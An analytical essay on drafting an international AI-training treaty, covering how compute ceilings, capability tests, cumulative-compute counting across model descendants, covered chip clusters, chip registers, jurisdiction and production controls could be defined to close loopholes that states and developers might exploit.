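Chips are easier to count than the computations they perform, and a limit on chips takes effect before training starts. But the number of chips determines only how fast a training run can go. The 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to make a large unmonitored run unattractive. Counting chips gives much less assurance at a large data centre, where 100,000 H100s that answer customers' questions all year could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month if their owner switched them to training.

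The hardware that runs services people use every day can also train very large models, so a hardware cap strict enough to prevent that training would also shut down the services. The problem would shrink if manufacturers stopped making chips that can train models, but as long as they make them, a count of chips is more useful for checking a compute limit than for replacing it.

### Combining compute with a capability test

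A treaty could use compute to decide when testing starts. For example, it might set a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and require tests of saved copies once a run passed 10^24 FLOP. Evaluators would not have to test thousands of small models, and they would test large ones before training ended. If a copy showed a forbidden ability, training would have to stop even if the run was still below the ceiling. This would address the problem that the Anthropic disclosure revealed, at least for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

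A treaty that limits both compute and capability should forbid any model that exceeds either limit. SALT II used the same "either" rule for missile weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compute limit misses 40% of dangerous models and a capability test misses 30%, independently of each other. A treaty that forbids models exceeding either limit would miss only 12% of dangerous models (0.4 × 0.3). One that forbids only models exceeding both would miss 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), which is worse than using either measure alone. In practice, developers would try to evade both limits at once, so an "either" rule would miss more than 12%. It would also stop more harmless models.

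The main objection to combining measures is that each added measure gives the parties more to dispute. For a capability test, they would have to agree on the tasks, the passing score, who runs the test and how much effort evaluators may put into getting a model's best performance. If each measure independently produced a contested result 10% of the time, a treaty with two measures would have a dispute in 19% of cases, and a treaty with four in 34%. A state has more reason to evade the limit if it expects a dispute to delay any response.

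The objection seems strong enough to rule out putting Kaplan's whole list into a treaty, but not to rule out a single capability test. Parties could still exchange loss figures without limiting them, much as the nuclear powers agreed to exchange geological data. A forbidden ability should stop a model even if it is under the compute ceiling, but passing the capability test should never excuse a model that is over it. Otherwise a state that had exceeded the ceiling could produce a reassuring test score and argue that it had done nothing wrong, since the treaty's purpose was to prevent dangerous models.

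## Defining a training run and counting its compute

A ceiling on compute restrains every party equally only if they all count the same operations. The drafter has to decide which computations are training, when to add successive runs together, how to convert between number formats, whether to include the compute used to generate data, who is responsible for a shared run, and how much measurement error to allow.

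Two existing texts answer some of these questions. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines a training run and its limits in articles II(4) to II(10) and applies them in article IV. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the thresholds in the AI Act. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

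According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company then has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, a company that makes a change that large takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

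| Point | Draft by Scher and colleagues | EU rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold applies to | A training run | The cumulative compute behind a model | The cumulative compute behind a model |
| Thresholds in FLOP | 10^24 (ban), 10^23 (ban on post-training), 10^22 (approval) | 10^23 (general-purpose model), 10^25 (systemic risk) | 10^26 |
| Later training of the same model | A separate run with its own limit | Part of the total, with the one-third rule for other companies' changes | Added to the original run if it is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or another material modification |
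| Effect of crossing the threshold | Training is forbidden or needs approval | Documents, tests and reports | Reports and published policies |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) works through many of the hard cases and warns that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to build models that comply technically but defeat the purpose of the count. It is an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

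### Which computations are training

Article II(5) of the treaty draft covers any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradient-based methods (the usual ones) or by any other kind of search or learning. It lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and large hyperparameter searches, in which developers try out different training settings. Because the definition is this broad, a government cannot exempt a run by calling it a test or a repair if the run changes the parameters.

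The line between pre-training and post-training is the weak point, because the pre-training limit is ten times the post-training limit. Pre-training is whatever comes before "any task- or domain-specific adaptation", and it can include reinforcement learning. A developer that wants to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning therefore has a reason to schedule it early and call it pre-training. It is also unclear whether the lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to new models. According to the commentary, it is meant for models older than the agreement, but article II(7) defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training, which as worded covers new models too. A single limit on total compute across all stages would remove both problems.

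Exemptions for good purposes are tempting here. Erben and colleagues advise against leaving out safety training, since it is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Article IV(4) of the draft treaty handles the matter better than a general exemption would, by letting the treaty's technical body authorise particular activities, such as medical technology, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The basic definition can then stay short:

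> "Training" means any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, whatever its purpose and whatever the developer calls it.

### Attempts, synthetic data and teacher models

This definition still leaves out the computation that generates training data, which in reinforcement learning can be nearly all of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the compute.

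Under their test, a computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. AlphaGo Zero's search meets the second condition. It would also count under the draft treaty, which names self-play and reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used for attempts that never feed into an update, which is too lenient for a treaty. A developer might generate a hundred attempts at each problem and train on the best five. The compute for the other ninety-five would not count, although the developer needed them to find the best five.

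Synthetic data is material that one model generates for another to train on. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it if the data is reusable, because any number of models can train on the same data and an auditor can seldom tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model. The Commission counts this compute toward the total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

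The difference can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a new model of 10 billion parameters on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six:

Generation: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

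Training the new model used about an eighth of a 10^24 ceiling, but adding the compute used to generate its data brings the total to 1.72 × 10^24, which is over. If several models train on the same data, all of the compute used to generate it should count toward each model. If it counted only toward the first, a developer could train a worthless model on the data and then train the real one without that compute being counted.

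Distillation is a related technique in which a "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", often by copying the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce those probabilities but not the compute used to train the teacher. The European Commission is stricter and counts the original model's compute as well as the distilled model's own, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

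The strict approach suits a treaty better, since a student can acquire abilities that would have cost far more to develop from scratch. But the public web already contains a great deal of text written by AI models. If every scrap of it made a new model somebody's student, nobody could train anything. The rule should cover outputs that a developer obtains in order to train on them:

> A Party shall count all computation that generates data or attempts for training a model, including data and attempts that the training does not use. A model descends from another model if a developer trains it on outputs obtained from the other model for that purpose.

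A company that trains on its chatbot's old conversations could argue that it generated them for customers, so the compute used to generate them should not count toward the training run. The parties could avoid a dispute about purpose by counting two operations per chatbot parameter for every generated token used in training, regardless of why the company generated it.

### Number formats

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths. Developers mostly train in 16-bit floating-point format (FP16) and increasingly in 8-bit (FP8), and halving the length typically doubles the speed. Article II(4) tells a party to count both the actual operations and their FP16 equivalent, and to use "whichever is higher". It gives no conversion factor. The draft's measure of chip speed multiplies operations by bit length, and the same method here would give these results:

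| Format | Actual operations | FP16 equivalent | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 32-bit | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |

A developer therefore cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers. But 32-bit training counts double, even though Erben and colleagues say it produces only a marginally better model for the same number of operations. They would count every operation equally, which is simpler. One reason to still give longer formats more weight is that programmers can sometimes pack two short multiplications into one long one.

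The gap is more serious if training stops using floating-point arithmetic. An experimental design called BitNet stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues calculate that the 6 in the usual formula, 6ND, could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total would drop from 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the ceiling, to about 1.7 × 10^23, a sixth of the ceiling. However, they derived 0.16 by comparing how much energy the operations use, so it understates how many operations the training run performs.

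American drafters anticipated part of this. The Biden order counted "integer or floating-point operations", as Pistillo and colleagues point out, and SB 53 does the same. The draft treaty refers to mathematical operations in general, although a determined lawyer could make something of the name "FLOP". It would be safer to set a minimum that does not depend on how the chips do the arithmetic:

> Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, whether on integers or floating-point numbers. An operation on numbers longer than 16 bits counts in proportion to their length. A Party shall count at least six operations for each active parameter per training token, or four if training holds that parameter fixed.

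Erben and colleagues count only "active" parameters, those that a model uses on each token, which settles the earlier question about DeepSeek-V3. The lower figure of four is their estimate for parameters that a developer freezes while training the rest.

The number format also affects how much compute inspectors should assume a site can perform. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of rated speed. An inspector who wants an upper bound on a site's compute should assume the faster format.

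### Five further runs on an old model

Suppose a company owns a model that it trained before the agreement. Once the agreement is in force, it trains the model five more times, with 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP in each run, and starts each run from the result of the last. The additional training comes to

5 × 0.9 × 10^23 = 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

which is four and a half times the draft's limit on post-training.

The company has a good case on the wording. Article IV(1) bans "any post-training run exceeding" the threshold, which most naturally means each run by itself. Each of the company's runs is below the threshold, and no article expressly adds runs together. The other parties could argue that five runs planned together are one "computational process", since Article II(5) treats a hyperparameter search as a single training run even though it consists of many trials. They could also cite the commentary,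 which describes the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI" and the lower one as a way to prevent large modifications to old models. An interpreter would take that purpose into account, and would give the commentary more weight if the parties had formally adopted it.

Article IV(2) of the draft provides a second safeguard. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a party must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The company would therefore need the consent of both governments five times, and either could refuse the second run because of the first. The technical body can also pause a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. This is a strong safeguard, but it depends on what the inspectors choose to do, because no article requires them to add up earlier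 runs. If they approve two or three in a row, the company will say that they have accepted its reading.

Approval also doesn't address smaller runs. The company could split the same training into fifty runs of 0.9 × 10^22 FLOP, none of which it would have to report. On the draft's assumptions, the 16 H100s allowed outside monitored sites could complete each run in under a week and all fifty in about eleven months. Article V(2) forbids the use of such chips for "prohibited training", but this training is prohibited only if the runs' compute is counted together. Article VIII restricts research on methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, but only a strained reading would apply that to saving a model and loading it again.

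The repair is to limit the model rather than the run:

> (1) No Party shall conduct or permit training that raises a model's cumulative compute above 10^24 FLOP. (2) A model's cumulative compute is all compute anyone has used to train it and every model from which it descends. Each computation counts once. A pause, or a change of name, owner or location, does not restart the count. (3) A model descends from another if its developer started from the other's parameters, merged them into it, or trained it on outputs obtained from the other for that purpose. (4) For a model that existed when this Agreement entered into force, and for its descendants, only compute used after that date counts, and the limit is 10^23 FLOP.

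The company can now complete its first run, but the second would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^23 and is forbidden. Only the first eleven of the fifty small runs would be allowed. Paragraph 4 gives old models a fixed starting point, much as SALT II did for missile silos, so the parties don't have to establish how much compute went into a model years ago.

This wording also handles honest restarts. If a chip fails and engineers resume from a saved copy, the count continues regardless of why they stopped. If they go back to an earlier copy and abandon a week's work, the abandoned version has no descendants, so its compute is not counted. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, but following the parameters gives the same result without requiring anyone to prove that a branch has been permanently abandoned. If the developer later merges the branch into another model, its compute is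 added back to the count.

The definition needs the phrase "each computation counts once" to cover merged models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, makes four copies, trains each on a different subject with another 2 × 10^23, and averages the results. The shared initial training counts once and the four branches count separately, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24, which is over the ceiling. Erben and colleagues recommend the same method for merging. But when existing models are combined into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token, they would count only the largest component. They admit that this could hide compute. Ten components of 9 × 10^23 each would count as 9 × 10^23 instead of 9 × 10^24, so a treaty should count the compute of every component.

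### The small university adaptation

Counting the compute used to train a model's predecessors can easily catch people whom nobody meant to restrain. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If a university hospital adapted it with 100 million tokens of medical notes, the extra training would take about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^8, or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and add less than a thousandth of one percent to the model's total. Without paragraph 4, the hospital would break the treaty, because the compute inherited from Llama is 38 times the ceiling.

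Another way to protect the hospital is to ignore small runs. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, took a similar approach. Pistillo and colleagues record that its separate threshold for fine-tuning would apply only if the compute also cost more than $10 million. A cost test would work poorly between states, since a government can set the price of its own electricity and chips. Another option is to permit changes below some share of the original compute, as the Commission does. The table shows how these remedies apply to the hospital and to the two ways of splitting a run, with Llama as the starting model.

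| Rule | Hospital, 2.4 × 10^20 | Five runs of 0.9 × 10^23 | Fifty runs of 0.9 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ancestry counts, limit 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same, but runs below 10^22 are exempt | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Only changes above one-third of the original compute are forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only later training counts, limit 10^23 in total | Allowed | Stopped at the second run | Stopped at the twelfth run |

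The one-third rule does worst because a third of Llama's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 13 times what the treaty allows for an entire new model. A limit set as a share of the original model's compute gives the largest allowance to whoever starts from the largest model. The additions can also compound. If each of five companies in turn adds 30% to the compute of the model it receives, none crosses the one-third threshold, but the final model has 3.7 times the original compute (1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7). The rule is still reasonable for the Commission, which wanted to spare most companies that fine-tune a model from the paperwork required of providers.

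The last rule in the table gives the right answer in all three cases, but it still has a cost. The hospital would have to find out how much training others had done on its version of Llama since the agreement. A company might also publish a version that had used up almost the whole allowance, leaving too little for the hospital's modest addition. A minimum size is useful here, provided that it applies to everything a developer adds and not to each run:

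> A developer need not count its own training of a model and that model's descendants if this totals less than 10^21 FLOP.

The hospital uses about a quarter of this amount. To add 10^23 FLOP under the exemption, a state would have to pass a model through at least a hundred separate developers, which would be slow and difficult to present as a coincidence.

A model's count should also include the compute used to train any earlier models it was built from. If a thousand hospitals each adapt the same model separately, the count for each version should include the original model's compute and that hospital's own adaptation, but not the other hospitals' adaptations unless somebody merges the versions.

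### Runs shared among firms or states

Suppose three states train one model together and each supplies 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The training run uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but each state can say that its own share was well below the threshold. Article IV(1) prohibits a party from conducting a run above the threshold or permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct one, but it does not specify how to treat one party's share of a joint run.

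Scher and colleagues did think about divided responsibility in their rules on research. Article VIII(4) forbids assisting, hosting or funding prohibited research, and the commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. They intend every state involved to be responsible for the part within its jurisdiction. They also restrict research on decentralised training that would let developers work outside monitored sites. The drafter could extend the same approach to training itself by charging the whole total to every participant:

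> A Party that contributes computation to a model, or permits anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, is responsible for the model's entire cumulative compute. A Party is not responsible for training that others carry out on parameters it has published or transferred, but the cumulative compute of those parameters carries over to any model trained from them.

The second sentence matters when states take turns training a model. If one state trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit, and hands it to another, the recipient can add only 10^23 FLOP. The same applies to parameters from a country outside the treaty. Because compute is counted for each model, the parties do not need to decide whether two companies are the same developer, except for the small exemption. A company would therefore gain very little from an arrangement like the orphan subsidiary.

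### Measurement error

A developer can calculate compute from its chips and their running time, or from the model's parameters and training tokens. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers disclosed enough information for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Chips usually achieve between 20% and 60% of their rated speed, so a party that reported 20% when the true figure was 60% would cut the chip-based estimate to a third of its correct value. This is a good reason to require both calculations and the logs behind them.

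Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the two results differ. This inconsistency is harmless in a study, but if it appeared in a treaty, a state close to the ceiling would rely on the annex. Either mean would also let a low estimate offset a high one. If the hardware records indicate 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the formula gives 0.75 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 0.99 × 10^24 and the state has complied. It would be better to use the higher figure and let the state explain the difference, for instance by showing that the same chips also did other work.

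The study also proposes that developers need not track techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute. This exemption is sensible for deciding who must file reports with the Commission, but under a cap, developers would treat the untracked compute as extra allowance. If the tracked 80% could reach 10^24, the total could reach 1.25 × 10^24.

The parties to the 150-kiloton limit tolerated slight, unintended breaches because nobody can predict a weapon's yield exactly or stop an explosion halfway. A developer can stop a training run at any step, so it can leave itself a margin below the ceiling and does not need one above it. Other states do need some allowance for error, because they have to estimate the compute from outside. Their estimates should be enough to open the records but not to prove a breach:

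> A Party shall calculate compute twice, once from its chip records and once from the model's parameters and training tokens. The higher figure applies unless the Party accounts for the difference. The limit includes no margin of error. If another Party's estimate exceeds the limit, it may examine the first Party's records, but the estimate alone does not establish a violation.

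## Deciding which chips and sites are covered

Chip records can confirm how much compute a model took only if they cover every chip that could have worked on it. Suppose a government declares 10,000 H100s, accounts for every hour of their use and shows that no model exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Another 10,000 H100s in a secret building, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, could reach that total in about 28 hours. A limit on training runs therefore also requires a limit on the hardware that anyone may keep outside monitored sites.

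*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. Inspectors would watch the known chips, follow new ones from the factory to a monitored site, and look for any that owners have hidden. Watching the known chips cannot make up for failing to find the hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a state that does forbidden research on secret clusters and then uses the monitored ones for larger training runs. Before anyone can search for hidden chips, the treaty has to specify how much hardware an owner must declare.

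### The covered chip cluster

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the "covered chip cluster" as its unit, and article V(1) requires every such cluster to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Under article II(16), a group of chips is a covered cluster if its combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. An H100 scores 15,824 on total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules, and has 80 gigabytes of memory. The limits are therefore:

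Speed: 16 × 15,824 = 253,184

Memory: 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building form a covered cluster.

An inspector can check the chips' location and connection speed by examining the equipment, but has to know what the chips are doing to establish that they work together. The figure of 25 gigabits is based on the assumption that slower links make training impractical. It is slower than the links inside an AI data centre and faster than almost any home connection. The assumption is weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines in different continents.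 It also cites Mueller, a sceptic who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to control all distributed computing.

The original definition measured clusters by speed alone. It already prohibited training spread over many small sites, since the sites would be working together, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny any connection with the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added the memory limit to deal with this, and estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such an operation. A cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit, as with the two weights in SALT II.

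The wording still needs work. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and read literally, all the chips in a country are a set. An interpreter would reject that reading because article V(2) lets owners keep smaller groups of chips outside declared sites, but each party would then have to supply its own. "Physically co-located" is undefined, so the parties could disagree about whether two buildings on the same street qualify. The articles are also inconsistent about a group of exactly 16 H100s, which is not a covered cluster under article II(16), although article V(2) describes the exempt groups as having "less than 16".

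The term "AI chips" is harder to pin down. Article II(12) defines them as chips "designed primarily for AI computations", and manufacturers could exploit "primarily" much as naval architects could exploit "exclusive purpose" in 1922. The article adds that other hardware may count if someone can effectively repurpose it. The commentary is stricter and would require monitoring of any chips that their owner could configure for AI.

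If the definition ignored purpose altogether, though, it would cover a lot of harmless equipment. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300, so a gaming café with 48 of them would have a covered cluster. That may be right, since on paper the café's cards are as fast as 16 H100s. But a recent laptop with a small AI processor scores about 320, and nobody wants inspectors in every office with 800 laptops. A minimum speed for the individual chip would exclude the laptops:

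> A covered cluster is any group of chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents or a combined memory above 1,280 gigabytes, if the chips are on one site, have one owner or operator, are joined at more than 25 gigabits per second, or have worked on the same computation. Chips count regardless of what their maker designed or sold them for. A chip slower than one-tenth of an H100-equivalent does not count unless the technical body lists it.

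The last phrase is there because a manufacturer could design a chip just below the minimum, as NVIDIA did with the export rules.

### How much sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working out how long an unmonitored owner would need. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and they assume that it achieves half of that:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

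10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2 years

The owner of sixteen H100s could reach the threshold for reporting a run in about a week but would need two years to reach the ceiling. Sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The commentary considers a lower limit of eight but warns that groups of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

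Other proposals set both limits much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Both proposals express the hardware limit in operations per second. The table gives these figures in H100-equivalents, assuming they refer to 16-bit arithmetic, and shows the result of the calculation above for the largest site each proposal would leave uncontrolled.

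| Proposal | Ceiling on one run | Site needs monitoring or a licence above | Time for the largest uncontrolled site to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 | About 300 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 | About 30 years |

With a low ceiling, the drafter must therefore regulate very small clusters. The other two proposals have a far wider margin, but only because they permit runs a thousand times larger.

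Faster chips do not loosen the limit, since a chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100s, but they let more people afford to reach it. If developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers, 16 H100-equivalents of suitable chips could perform 10^24 operations in one year instead of two. Such chips double their speed each time the numbers get half as long, so their total processing performance stays the same.

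Better algorithms are a greater threat to the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, after two years 16 chips could train in 81 days a model that would originally have taken them two years. To preserve the original margin, the treaty would have to lower the limit to about five H100-equivalents after one year and to less than one after three. At the higher rate, the limit would fall below a single RTX 4090 within a year. These rates come from a period of unrestricted research, and the draft restricts research largely to slow this progress. If that fails, the hardware limit will fail however the treaty defines a cluster, because inspectors cannot monitor every gaming computer.

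### Inventories, transfers and broken chips

Article V gives each party 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared sites and file a register. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. The party must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, wait for the technical body to approve the transfer and let inspectors observe it.

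Much of the inventory could come from existing records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, but Scher and colleagues note that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. The secret building described at the start of this section would need only 1% of that million.

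The draft bans several ways of avoiding registration. A party may not break up a covered cluster, conceal it or reassign its chips so that it no longer qualifies. Owners of smaller groups of chips may not combine them into a covered cluster or rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring". These bans are useful, but the rotation ban requires proof of intent, and a company that moves eight chips every month can always give a business reason.

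They also come too late to stop anyone from dispersing chips before the treaty takes effect, as the Soviet Union did with the equipment it moved east of the Urals. Barnett thinks states that see a prohibition coming might stockpile chips in the same way.

"Transfer" has no definition in the draft. A company that moves chips between two of its own buildings could say that it has transferred nothing, because the owner is the same. Yet the notice requirement applies to "any" transfer of AI chips, which could include the sale of one second-hand card. The commentary seems to expect monitoring only of sales above one H100-equivalent. If every party ignores the rule for small sales, that practice may later support a narrow reading of it for large ones. A better approach is to attach the duty to the chip, as the previous section attached the compute count to the model's parameters:

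> A chip that was part of a covered cluster at any time since [the date negotiations opened] remains covered, wherever it is and however few chips are with it, until the technical body releases it or certifies its destruction. A transfer is any change in a covered chip's location, owner or operator.

With this wording, nobody has to prove why an owner split a cluster. Because the date is early, a party must also account for chips it dispersed during the negotiations.

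Article V(7) already takes this approach to broken chips. Chips fail regularly in large data centres, so a party could write off working ones as scrap and use them elsewhere. The draft treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the technical body arranges certification of their destruction, and it forbids salvaging or reselling their parts without permission.

### Persons and places

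The obligations in article V apply to clusters within a party's "jurisdiction". A state's jurisdiction includes its territory but can also extend to its citizens and companies abroad, and the draft does not specify whether it uses this broader meaning. If an American company's subsidiary runs a cluster in a country outside the treaty, the American government could argue that the cluster is outside its jurisdiction.

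States can regulate by both place and person. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter restricting access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, an interview with the former official Chris McGuire about the letter, also covers a loophole for overseas subsidiaries that needed an emergency fix one Sunday. A treaty body that decides by consensus could not count on amending its text that quickly.

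Renting lets a company use chips in another country. The draft covers this well when a foreign customer rents chips in a member state, because inspectors monitor the site whoever the customer is, but badly when a company from a member state rents chips in a country outside the treaty. A register of chip locations would not reveal these rentals either. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) distinguish checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what for, and think that governments could introduce such checks within about a year. They wrote about American export controls but suggest that the same methods could support international agreements.

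*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns of "compute structuring", in which a customer divides a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The name comes from banking. American banks must add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, and splitting them to avoid a report is itself a crime. But a bank cannot see deposits at other banks, and a cloud provider cannot see what its customers run elsewhere. Providers would need to report each customer's compute use to a common body that could add it up.

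Article VI(4) of the draft presumes that parties will refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty, though companies from those countries may still rent monitored chips in member states. Since members can keep and make chips, this also gives countries a reason to join. Article VI(5) requires authorisation to sell non-members any other "advanced" chip. Article II(11) sets the standard for "advanced" at 28 nanometres, a manufacturing process from about 2011, so the rule arguably covers ordinary phones and cars.

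Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could hardly join as a state over China's objections. As a non-member, it would face a presumption in article VI(4), as worded, against selling lithography machines to its chipmakers. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear safeguards, in which Taiwan considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors. Article VI should therefore treat any territory that accepts the treaty's inspections as a member for trade purposes.

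Demands for exemption are most likely to come from military sites, but the draft does not exempt them. Article VII(5) allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This is better than an exemption, because the dispute over Soviet naval infantry showed the danger of letting coverage depend on which service owns the equipment. But governments would have a strong incentive to call a site sensitive, and keeping such sites small would not make lighter checks safe, because on the draft's assumptions a military site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

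The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 offers a good phrase for bases, ships and other awkward places. It forbids certain nuclear tests "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". A training treaty could add a rule for persons:

> A Party shall register covered chips in any place under its jurisdiction or control, including military sites. If the Party, its nationals, or companies controlled by either own, operate or rent covered chips elsewhere, the Party shall also register those chips, unless another Party has registered them.

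"Control" should include the power to direct a company by any means, so that dividing up its shares does not remove the duty. The rule does not give inspectors access to a country outside the treaty. If inspectors cannot get access, the party should have to stop its companies from using the chips there.

### Controlling production

Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors follow each AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared cluster, and production halts at any factory where they cannot do this. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United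 States and China, may also cap annual output.

There is a case for a cap even if inspectors can track every new chip. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that computing power keeps growing while all parties honour a pause, so a state that defects in secret can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. Suppose a state can divert 1% of the world's chips and the total doubles every year. After three years it can divert eight times as many and finish the same run in an eighth of the time. In the paper's model, if monitoring costs half the assumed amount, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8, but Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

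In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that proposes controlling chips mainly through their production. Under their "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as inference-only ones became available. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. In the English version, published in Mint, they add that internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training chips for declared research.

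The proposal relies on the same supply bottlenecks. Shipping one of ASML's advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The proposal also relies on the size of frontier training runs. Fithian told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to pass off as something else.

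The ten-year figure is the most doubtful part. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would then take 1.7 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could perform in 12 days. A shortage of training chips would slow the experiments that produce better algorithms, so the decline might be much smaller. But the pause could last ten years only if it slowed research greatly, which would probably require the treaty to restrict research as well.

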